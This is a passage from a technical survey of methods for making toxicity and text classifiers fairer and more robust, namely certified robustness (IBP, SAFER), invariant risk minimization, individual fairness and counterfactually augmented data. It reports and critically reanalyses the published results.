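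Others select pairs by how much the swap changes the model's output. Lohia adds copies of the texts for which at least one swap changed the predicted label. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, keep the gender-swapped copies that change the output most, along with a random share of the originals. On three datasets of toxic or sexist text, this gave better fairness scores than full augmentation with at most half the examples, and AUC fell by no more than 3%. Zayed and colleagues calculate demographic parity and equalized odds on templates with the gender words swapped, so the scores are weak evidence of gaps in real comments. Selecting the largest changes may also favor copies whose inherited labels are wrong, because a good classifier's output should change a lot on an asymmetric pair.

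Unsuitable swaps may be common in real comments. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two judges checked rule-based identity swaps in Civil Comments, and neither accepted more than 29% of them. They rejected most because the swap changed a claim about the group, as in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. Many training pairs therefore differ in more than the identity term, although the toxicity label can still be correct, since the sentence about the baker stays harmless if the couple is straight.

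In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) extend pairing to language models that write free text. They use about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, each labelled for whether the difference should affect the answer. They train the model to respond consistently only when the difference shouldn't matter. Matching the model's word probabilities on the two prompts, the closest equivalent of logit pairing, would also penalize harmless differences such as "he" and "she". Their preferred methods instead compare the quality scores that a separate model gives the answers.

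## Certified robustness to word substitution

Logit pairing brings a classifier's scores for swapped texts closer together on average, but it guarantees nothing about any particular text. Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given text, no combination of substitutions from a fixed set would change the prediction. Pruksachatkun and colleagues at Amazon Alexa tested whether training a classifier for such guarantees also makes its error rates more equal across groups.

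Trying every combination of word substitutions isn't feasible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let each word in a film review change to any of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used two methods that avoid listing every version.

### Interval bound propagation

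Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates limits on what the network could output. Suppose a text contains only the word "sad", which can be replaced with "unhappy" or "gloomy". The network represents each word by two numbers, a and b. The score is 2a − b, and a positive score means toxic.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sad | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| unhappy | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| gloomy | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

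IBP uses the smallest box that contains all three words, with a between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.6 and 0.9. The highest score in the box is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so IBP can't certify the text even though all three words get a harmless score. That highest score comes from the corner where a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, which doesn't correspond to any word. In a real network, each layer turns the intervals from the previous layer into new ones, until the last layer gives an interval for the score.

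Training then minimizes a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst loss possible within the box:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss.

Certified training pushes the worst-case score to the correct side of the threshold, partly by moving the word vectors so that the boxes around allowed substitutes fit them more tightly. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the method proves that the classifier is right under every allowed substitution.

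On film reviews, Jia and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network fell to 7.9% accuracy when an algorithm searched for damaging word substitutions. With IBP training, accuracy under the same attack was 75.0%, and certified accuracy was 74.2%. IBP training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

IBP works poorly in deep networks because the intervals widen at every layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they become too wide to be useful with BERT.

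### SAFER

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by using only the classifier's outputs. Each word has a list of up to 100 related words. SAFER makes many copies of a text, replacing every word with a random choice from its list, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' lists mostly overlap, so the random copies come from nearly the same pool and the vote can't shift much. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between word i's list and the list of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

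s = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ.

The prediction is safe if the winning label leads by more than 2s. Suppose 95% of the copies are classified as harmless and 5% as toxic, a lead of 0.90, and every overlap is 0.9. For a text of five words, 2s = 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.82, so SAFER certifies the prediction. For six words, 2s is 0.94, which is more than the lead, so SAFER can't certify it. Real texts can be much longer and still be certified, because a word without synonyms has an overlap of 1 and adds nothing to s. SAFER estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so its guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

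Longer lists make the vote more stable but the copies less like the original. On film reviews, a convolutional network with lists of 20 words had 88.5% accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 words they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%. BERT with lists of 100 words reached 87.4% certified accuracy.

SAFER builds its lists by following chains of synonyms, which can reach words far in meaning from the original. When Jia and colleagues followed such chains in their own data, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group that included both "good" and "terrible". SAFER keeps only the closest words in a chain, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* still attributes SAFER's drop in ordinary accuracy, from 96% to 82%, to unrelated words. Researchers have since extended the approach to large language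 models, as in *CluCERT* (2025), which also takes a vote over copies with randomly replaced words.

### Results on comments and biographies

The standard lists of substitutes contain few identity swaps. For example, "girl" can become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". Any gain in group fairness would therefore have to come mostly from the model relying less on single words in general. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also trained versions with gender pairs such as "he" and "she" added to the lists.

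They used IBP with a convolutional network and SAFER with BERT. For toxicity they took the Civil Comments data from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition on unintended bias, with groups defined by gender and sexual orientation. The equalized odds score is FPED plus TPED, so lower is better:

| Training | AUC | FPED | TPED | Equalized odds score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 27.0% |
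| IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 93.4% |
| IBP with gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 91.2% |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 95.0% |
| SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 | 96.7% |
| SAFER with gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 | 91.7% |

IBP cut the score by 64% and SAFER by 48%. These are large improvements, but IBP also made the ranking of comments noticeably worse, while SAFER didn't.

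The second dataset was Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from the web. The full collection has 397,340 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography, with the first sentence removed because it names the occupation. The groups are women and men. A low TPR for female surgeons, for example, means that the classifier often fails to recognize them as surgeons. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' own test, a simple word-based classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones.

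Here the gains from standard IBP and SAFER were small:

| Training | Accuracy | TPED | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 78.7% | 0.131 | 11.5% |
| IBP | 74.3% | 0.127 | 70.2% |
| IBP with gender swaps | 74.9% | 0.104 | 71.1% |
| BERT, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.148 | 16.4% |
| SAFER | 74.4% | 0.134 | 72.6% |
| SAFER with gender swaps | 76.1% | 0.097 | 73.3% |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues say that IBP improved fairness more than other bias-reduction methods on both datasets, but their figures for the biographies don't support this. Three of the other methods, used without IBP, reduced TPED to between 0.106 and 0.118, and all three kept more accuracy than IBP.

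The gains may be small partly because biographies reveal gender in many ways. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words like "she" and "his", a neural network could still guess gender from the remaining text 68% of the time, using clues such as "husband" and "mother". Making a classifier robust to synonym swaps does little about such clues, since "husband" and its synonyms all point to the same gender.

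### Why gender swaps helped on one dataset only

Adding gender swaps to the lists lowered TPED on the biographies with both methods. On the comments, the equalized odds score was worse than with standard IBP or SAFER, but still much better than with ordinary training.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the added pairs were too narrow. The pairs covered only men and women, but the comment data also include transgender and non-binary people and several sexual orientations. The swaps may therefore have improved fairness only for comments about men and women. This would explain why the other groups didn't benefit, but not why the total got worse.

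Another possibility is that the IBP model with gender swaps moved part of the way back towards ordinary behaviour, wrongly flagging more comments and doing so unevenly. With IBP, the whole increase came from FPED, which rose from 0.005 to 0.062, while TPED fell slightly. AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.947, close to that of the ordinary network. AUC also rose with SAFER, from 0.918 to 0.968, which is strange because a longer list of substitutions should make the task harder.

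The result could also be due to chance. Pruksachatkun and colleagues don't mention repeating any run. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained 14 language models on data from the same competition and found that changing only the random seed could move a model's equalized odds gap by up to 0.05. They measured the gap for one topic at a time, such as any mention of religion, so a sum over many groups could vary more. The gender swaps changed the score by 0.053 with IBP and 0.061 with SAFER. Speech recognition results also vary with the seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six runs that differed only in their seed, and the results for Black speakers varied 2.7 times as widely as the confidence interval from a single run would suggest.

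Seed noise of this size could explain the effect of the gender swaps and the change from 0.131 to 0.127 on the biographies. It is much less likely to explain a fall from 0.508 to 0.184.

### Fewer flags or fairer flags

The larger doubt about the results on comments is that FPED and TPED can both fall just because a model flags fewer comments. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of all harmless comments and 4.5% of those that mention each of eight groups. FPED is then 8 × 0.025 = 0.20, about the same as for the ordinary network. If a new model wrongly flags one fortieth as many comments of every kind, FPED falls to 0.005, the figure for IBP, but the model is still more than twice as likely to wrongly flag a harmless comment if the comment mentions one of the groups. Similarly, TPED would fall from 0.311 to 0.179 if the model flagged 42% fewer toxic comments in every group.

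Pruksachatkun and colleagues don't report overall FPR or TPR, so readers can't check whether something similar happened here. AUC isn't enough to tell, because a model can rank comments well and still score nearly all of them below 0.5.

Certified accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Baldini and colleagues point out that a program that always answers "normal" would be right about 92% of the time on this data. Because its answer never changes, its certified accuracy would also be about 92%, and its equalized odds score would be zero. IBP's certified accuracy of 93.4% is only slightly higher. A model could reach it by passing every harmless comment and provably catching fewer than a fifth of the toxic ones.

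Pruksachatkun and colleagues also combined IBP with the three bias-reduction methods, and the results fit this suspicion:

| IBP combined with | Certified accuracy | FPED | TPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the training comments | 94.2% | 0.002 | 0.163 |
| Nothing | 93.4% | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| Gender swaps | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| A second network that tries to detect the group | 90.1% | 0.192 | 0.281 |
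| Word vectors with gender information removed | 89.0% | 0.169 | 0.290 |

All five models have a certified accuracy of about 90%, but the last two are nearly as unfair as the ordinary network, so certified robustness alone doesn't produce equal error rates. The two models with almost no FPED are also the only ones above 92%. A model below 92% must either flag some harmless comments or lack a guarantee that a substitution won't make it flag them.

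The way Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose their training settings may have encouraged this. They picked the learning rate, among other things, by minimizing

FPED + TPED + (1 − certified accuracy) + (1 − task performance).

AUC measures task performance on the comments. A model that ranked comments as well as the ordinary network but flagged none of them would have a sum of about 0.12. The published figures for IBP add up to 0.34.

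There is some evidence that the models' use of identity words changed. Pruksachatkun and colleagues took 488 comments that the ordinary network had wrongly flagged and the IBP model had passed, and used the explanation tool LIME to list the five most influential words in each. Gender words appeared 37 times for the ordinary network and 23 times for the IBP model. For SAFER, on 182 comments, the count fell from 69 to 37. But in the IBP comparison, gender words made up only about 1.5% of the 2,440 words listed for the ordinary network, so they can't have caused most of the false positives that IBP removed. The count also doesn't show what happened to words like "gay".

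Voting over random copies could also make a model flag less. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) proved that this kind of averaging shrinks the regions a classifier assigns to some classes, which makes accuracy more unequal between classes, and that training on the noisy copies doesn't necessarily fix it. Their work was not about text, but a similar effect is plausible here. If a comment is toxic because of one insult, many of the random copies will lack it, and the vote may go to "harmless".

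A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that they all flag the same share of comments, and then compare the groups. BPSN and BNSP AUC would also help.

Even a real gain would be limited to the setting tested. The certificates cover substitutions from a fixed list, not added or deleted words, and the test comments came from the same collection as the training comments. A certified accuracy of 93.4% therefore doesn't show how the model would perform on another site. Pruksachatkun and colleagues studied only gender and sexual orientation, and left race and other attributes to later work.

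### Later evidence

No study seems to have directly replicated the group results on text. The closest, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia and Jigsaw comments, then searched for texts whose predicted label changed when a term for a country, ethnicity, race or religion was swapped. Certified training fixed 61.0% of these cases on average, about the same as the 60.2% from adding such cases to the training data. The paper doesn't compare certified training with an ordinary model retrained from scratch, which might also have got some of the cases right. It also doesn't report error rates by group.

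*Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) offers some indirect support. Its training method is designed to improve robustness but does not certify it. On two toxicity datasets, the model's false positive and false negative rates were more equal between texts about men and texts about women than ordinary BERT's were.

Outside text, the evidence is less encouraging. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reviews research on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors, and concludes that this training tends to widen performance gaps between classes. These classes are the labels a model predicts, not social groups.

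*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) did compare social groups, using census records to predict who earns over $50,000. On unaltered records, adversarial training of the simpler model barely changed the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, from 19.0 to 18.5 percentage points. The gap in true positive rates rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points in that model and from 8.0 to 8.7 in a small neural network. With only three runs each, and a standard deviation of four to five points between runs, neither increase is certain.

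## Learning features that hold across environments

Invariant learning prepares a classifier for text from a new website, rather than for changed words as certified training does. It uses training data from several sources, called environments, and keeps only the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. The classifier should then ignore mentions of a group, because their link to toxicity varies from forum to forum.

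### One predictor for every environment

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), in 2019. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the link between colour and digit reversed between training and testing. According to Adragna and colleagues, an ordinary model classified 17% of the test images correctly, and IRM classified 66.9% correctly.

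IRM treats a classifier as two parts. Φ turns a text into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible choice for Φ in every training environment.

When this condition holds, comments with the same features are equally likely to be toxic in every environment, which is closer to calibration than to equalized odds.

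Checking the condition directly would mean finding the best w in each environment for every candidate Φ, which is too hard. The practical version puts the whole classifier into Φ, multiplies its output (a logit) by a number w fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

loss = Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if making every prediction in that environment slightly more or less confident wouldn't reduce the loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty, as in logit pairing.

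Suppose a classifier uses only whether a comment mentions a certain group, which half of all comments do. In the first environment, 80% of comments with the mention and 20% of those without it are toxic. In the second, the figures are 90% and 10%. Ordinary training on both would settle on scores of 0.85 and 0.15, which are too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. The slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to only 0.015, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.85. But with λ = 100, the penalty is 1.5 and the total is 2.35. Scoring every comment at 0.5 would give a lower total of 1.39. A strong penalty therefore makes the classifier stop using the mention, while a feature with the same link to toxicity in both environments adds no penalty.

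### Civil Comments with the link reversed

Adragna and colleagues tried IRM on the Civil Comments texts that have identity labels. For each of four groups, they sampled two training environments and a test environment of equal size. Half the comments in each were toxic, and half were about the group. Of the comments about the group, 80% were toxic in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, only 10% of the comments about the group were toxic, compared with 90% of the other comments.

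A pretrained language model converted each comment into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression classified it. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs:

| Group mentioned | Training environments, ordinary | Training environments, IRM | Test, ordinary | Test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
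| NeuroDiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

"NeuroDiverse" covers comments about mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities. Each figure includes both comments that mention the group and comments that don't.

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but a test accuracy of 58.1% is still poor when guessing would get 50%. To estimate what a fully invariant model could achieve, Adragna and colleagues trained a model on comments that mention no group, which reached 80.3%. For comments about Black people and their comparison set, IRM closed about a third of the gap to 80.3%.

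They also measured fairness in the test environment. Their equalized odds distance is the average of the FPR gap and the false negative rate gap between comments that mention the group and comments that don't. All figures are percentage points:

| Group mentioned | Equalized odds distance, ordinary | Equalized odds distance, IRM | Demographic parity distance, ordinary | Demographic parity distance, IRM |
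|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.6 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| NeuroDiverse | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

### Why accuracy and fairness improved together

The design of the experiment ties the two results together. All the environments draw on the same collection, so a model's error rate on each type of comment should stay about the same. Only the mix changes:

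| Type of comment | Share in training environments | Share in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about the group | 42.5% | 5% |
| Harmless, not about the group | 42.5% | 5% |
| Harmless, about the group | 7.5% | 45% |
| Toxic, not about the group | 7.5% | 45% |

A model that treats the mention as a sign of toxicity does well on the first two types and badly on the last two. Moving to the test environment shifts 37.5 percentage points from each of the easy types to each of the hard ones, so

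drop in accuracy = 0.375 × (FPR gap + false negative rate gap) = 0.75 × equalized odds distance.

For mentions of Black people, the formula predicts a drop in accuracy of 37.2 points for the ordinary model, and the actual drop was 37.1. For IRM it predicts 22.4, and the actual drop was 22.5. The other six predictions are also within a point. The smaller equalized odds distance and the smaller drop in accuracy therefore measure the same result, so the fairness figures add little independent evidence.

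The same reasoning implies that the IRM model was also fairer in the training environments, where it was 4.7 points less accurate than the ordinary model. On a new forum, it would make more errors overall than the ordinary model if the link between mention and toxicity was as strong as in training, but fewer if the link reversed.

Demographic parity got worse for LGBTQ, but this is probably an improvement. A perfect classifier would flag 10% of the comments about the group and 90% of the others, a distance of 80 points. The published accuracies imply that the ordinary model flagged comments about LGBTQ people slightly more often than other comments, while the IRM model flagged them slightly less often, which is closer to what a perfect classifier would do.

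The NeuroDiverse result is an exception, since accuracy didn't improve and the fall in the equalized odds distance was smaller than the variation between runs. The ordinary model may have had trouble recognizing NeuroDiverse comments, which would leave IRM with little to correct. Adragna and colleagues also tested adding a yes-or-no indicator of the group to the input. The ordinary model's test accuracy then fell by 16.0 points for NeuroDiverse, more than for any other group. IRM's accuracy fell by 5.7 points for NeuroDiverse and about 2 points for each of the other groups, so it still relied on the indicator, but less than the ordinary model did.

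### Comment length and the choice of settings

Adragna and colleagues suspected that the IRM model was relying on the length of the comment. To check, they represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but only the sum tends to grow with length. They kept the group indicator in the input and averaged the accuracies over the four groups:

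| Comment represented by | Training environments, ordinary | Training environments, IRM | Test, ordinary | Test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

With averages, IRM did no better than guessing. The ordinary model got 12% in the test environment, close to the 10% a model would get by following the mention alone. Adragna and colleagues conclude that length was probably the stable feature, which is plausible because Dixon and colleagues had found that toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be short. Models also pick up length in other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*).

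The test is confounded, though, because averaging also makes the text's numbers much smaller relative to the indicator, and the training discouraged large weights. The models may have neglected the meaning of the text for these reasons, since an average of word vectors still contains information about which words a comment uses.

If the model did rely on length, it used a feature that was related to toxicity in a stable way across its training environments but does not make a comment toxic. Adragna and colleagues expect such a model to do worse on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. More varied training environments would help because they would share fewer accidental features.

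They also chose the settings in a way that favours good test results. They tried 50 random combinations for each method, discarded those that overfitted, and kept the one with the best accuracy on the training and test environments together. Both methods had this advantage, and the original IRM experiments also used the test data this way. But a developer preparing for an unfamiliar forum has no labelled comments from it, so they couldn't choose settings like this. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments would have favoured ordinary training, which was about 3 to 6 points better there.

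Adragna and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because they expected simple models to learn misleading correlations more readily and so benefit more from invariant risk minimization (IRM). Larger models might therefore benefit less.

### A later test with BERT

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared ordinary training with 17 alternatives, including IRM. They fine-tuned BERT and chose the settings on data with the same misleading link as the training data, without using the test set. In one task, the link was between toxicity and mentions of Black people in Civil Comments. In another, it was between hate speech and the source of the text, one of two datasets. The table gives accuracy in the worse of the two groups or sources after the link reversed:

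| Training | Civil Comments | Two hate speech sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 51% |
| IRM | 54% | 51% |
| Downsampling | 72% | 61% |

Downsampling discards training examples until the group or source no longer predicts the label. It worked far better than IRM, whose 3-point gain on Civil Comments is well within the variation between runs.

But IRM had little chance of working here, because Tan and colleagues used the comments that mention Black people as one environment and the remaining comments as the other. About 20% of comments were toxic in one environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that looks only at the mention and gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8 predicts as well as that information allows in both environments, so IRM doesn't penalize it. IRM can detect a misleading link only if the link's strength differs between environments, as it did in Adragna and colleagues' design.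 A developer with comments from a single site can't create that difference just by splitting them by group.

Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the link in the test data. The ordinary model's accuracy in the worse group fell almost linearly as the link moved away from its strength in the training data. They recommend running this stress test before deployment. It seems worth running whatever the training method, because ordinary test accuracy didn't reliably predict which models would stay accurate when the link changed.

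### When full invariance costs too much

A feature can be informative in every environment and still mean different things in different places. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, point out that remarks about identity may be toxic when people aim them at outsiders but harmless in a discussion within the group. They illustrate the problem with an equation:

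Y = X₁ + cX₂ + noise,

where c varies between environments. IRM keeps X₁ and discards X₂ because its effect isn't constant, even though X₂ would improve predictions wherever c is known. Their alternative, partial invariance, sorts the environments into sets of similar ones and applies IRM within each set.

The 2021 paper tests this only on simulated numbers. Each of 24 environments has two classes that follow bell curves, which shift slightly from one environment to the next. The classifier is a single threshold, and fairness means the error rate varies little between environments. Splitting the environments into sets reduced average error but made error rates less equal when neighbouring environments overlapped heavily. Splitting could improve both when they overlapped little and the classes were easy to tell apart.

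Perfect equality means little in this experiment, because only an infinite threshold is optimal in all 24 environments, and it gives every item the same label.

Two years later, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) reported results on text. The shift between training and test data came from natural changes over time rather than resampling. One task was to tell which of two AI conferences had published a paper, with training papers from 2006 to 2017 and test papers from 2018 to 2020. The other was to label terms in computer science papers as tasks, methods and so on, with training papers from 1980 to 2009 and test papers from 2010 to 2016.

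| Training | Conference | Scientific terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all years | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| IRM, all years | 84.6% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, recent years only (best version) | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| Partial invariance (best version) | 88.2% | 81.2% |

Full invariance did slightly worse than ordinary training on both tasks, which supports the argument that it can do more harm than good. The case for partial invariance is weaker, because dropping the older papers gave most of the same gain on the conference task, and with three runs per method the remaining differences could be noise. The tasks involve no identity groups, so they don't show whether partial invariance would make a toxicity classifier fairer.

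The idea would also be harder to apply to forums, which, unlike years, have no natural order. Someone would have to decide which forums are similar, and the classifier would need to know which set a new comment belongs to. The 2021 paper mentions both problems and leaves them to later work.

### Individual fairness and new domains

IRM starts from robustness and hopes for fairness. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, also look at the opposite direction. Individual fairness requires similar inputs to get similar predictions:

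|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Here L is a constant and d is a distance that is small when two texts differ only in something like an identity term. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict occupations on data with few female attorneys. If its predictions don't depend on names and pronouns, it should perform better on new data with more female attorneys.

For squared error, they prove a bound that holds in every domain close enough to the training domain:

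error in the new domain ≤ 4 × (training-domain error + change in predictions + change in correct answers).

Each of the two changes is the largest average squared change that small shifts in the texts can cause. Training for individual fairness reduces the first change but can't reduce the second, so the guarantee is useful only if the correct answers are nearly the same for similar texts. Asymmetric pairs violate this condition. The main theorems also assume that a given text deserves the same label in both domains, which may not be true of two forums with different norms.

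Mukherjee and colleagues tested four individual fairness methods, including counterfactual logit pairing. On Bias in Bios, they took the lower of the accuracies for women and men in each occupation and averaged the results:

| Training | Average of the lower accuracies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% |
| Logit pairing | 79.9% |
| SenSR | 80.2% |
| SenSeI | 80.2% |
| GLIF | 77.6% |

SenSR and SenSeI train the model against the most damaging small changes to its inputs. GLIF instead penalizes the model for making different predictions on texts that are close under the fairness distance. Three of the four methods gained about 2 points for the worse-off gender in each occupation, several times the variation between runs. However, the experiment didn't test the models on biographies from a new source.

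On the toxicity data, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of harmless comments that the models passed, averaged over groups. They report that the fairness methods improved this share, but not how many toxic comments about each group the models missed. SenSeI's balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.1%, so the models probably passed more harmless comments but also missed more toxic ones, as happened with logit pairing in Garg and colleagues' experiment.

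They then tried the reverse, using domain adaptation methods to make a classifier fairer. One of these, DANN, trains a second network to predict which domain a text came from, while the classifier learns features that make this prediction difficult. For toxicity, comments with any of 50 identity terms formed one domain and comments without them formed the other. The best of the three methods made predictions more consistent when the terms were swapped, but none matched SenSeI, which gave 77.3% of comments the same label across swaps. The choice of domains may explain this, because the classifier is trained to ignore whether a comment names a group, while a swap test changes which group it names. In Tan and colleagues' later test on Civil Comments, DANN reached only 45% in the worse group, compared with 51% for ordinary training.

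## Training on minimal edits that flip the label

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) pairs a training text with a version edited as little as possible to change its correct label, and the classifier trains on both. For example, an editor might change "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants", which changes the label from hateful to harmless. Because the two texts differ in only one word, the classifier learns that this word affects the label. Swap augmentation instead changes the identity term and keeps the label, which teaches the classifier to ignore the term.

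Training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) usually makes classifiers of sentiment, sexism and hate speech more accurate on text from new sources. But it can also make them flag more harmless texts that mention a group, especially when the edits change the identity term.

### How the edits break misleading links

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Each revised review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes.

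Suppose 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of those are negative. Horror films can be good or bad, so the workers have no reason to change the word. Their edited copies therefore include 70 positive and 30 negative reviews with "horror". In the combined data, 100 reviews with the word are positive and 100 are negative, so the word no longer predicts the label. A simple word-counting classifier treated "horror" as a negative sign and "romantic" as a positive one when trained on the original reviews, but not when trained on the combined data.

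To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 1,700 originals plus 1,700 edits with training on 3,400 originals. With the edits, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three new sources, training with the edits did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. On ordinary film reviews, however, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

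In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues applied the idea to sexism. Crowd workers turned sexist texts, mostly tweets, into non-sexist ones, but did not turn non-sexist texts into sexist ones. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Training on the edits made classifiers much better at recognizing edited texts. The gain was smaller on a different kind of source, statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism, where the best model's F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

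### Editing the identity term

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) divides the edits into two types. Construct-driven edits change words tied directly to the construct, which is whatever the classifier is supposed to detect. For sexism, these are gender words, and for hate speech, they are identity terms or slurs. For example, one edit changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". Construct-agnostic edits make other changes, such as adding a negation.

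By their count, 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity term, while 55% changed a word expressing emotion or judgement, though an edit can do both. These figures come from word lists, which classified 89 of 100 hand-checked pairs correctly.

Training on CAD again helped on new sources and hurt on the original one. The scores are for BERT and use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

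| Task | New source, ordinary | New source, CAD | Original source, ordinary | Original source, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The gain in out-of-domain robustness didn't extend to word substitution. Sen and colleagues say that CAD neither helped nor hurt when a program replaced words with synonyms, but it appears to have hurt in their hate speech results, where the ordinary model's score fell from 0.98 to 0.96 and the CAD model's from 0.93 to 0.85.

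Construct-driven edits create a problem for fairness because a gender word that editors often remove becomes a better predictor of sexism. In the film reviews, by contrast, "horror" lost its link to the label because nobody edited it. Suppose every sexist training text mentions gender and so do half of the non-sexist ones. If the two labels are equally common, 67% of the texts that mention gender are sexist. If half of the non-sexist texts are then replaced with edited ones, four fifths of which no longer mention gender, that share rises to 74%.

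The sexism classifiers changed as this example suggests. In Samory and colleagues' word-counting model, the weight of "man" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.05 to 2.80. The weight of "women" rose to 3.19 from at most 1.80, since the word had not been among the five strongest signs before. "People", "kid" and "person" became the strongest signs that a text was not sexist.

Sen and colleagues found the same tendency in 2021 and counted it as a success. They treated gender words and identity-based slurs as "core" features, which a good classifier should rely on, and their CAD models ranked these words higher. But they warned that this could cause false positives when people describe abuse they have faced.

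### False positives on texts with identity terms

A year later, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They trained BERT and logistic regression, a word-counting model, on the same data. The sexism collection had 2,854 original texts and 912 edited ones, and the edited texts were all non-sexist. The hate speech collection had 12,291 originals and 10,948 edits in both directions. Edited texts made up a quarter of the CAD training set for sexism and about half of the one for hate speech.

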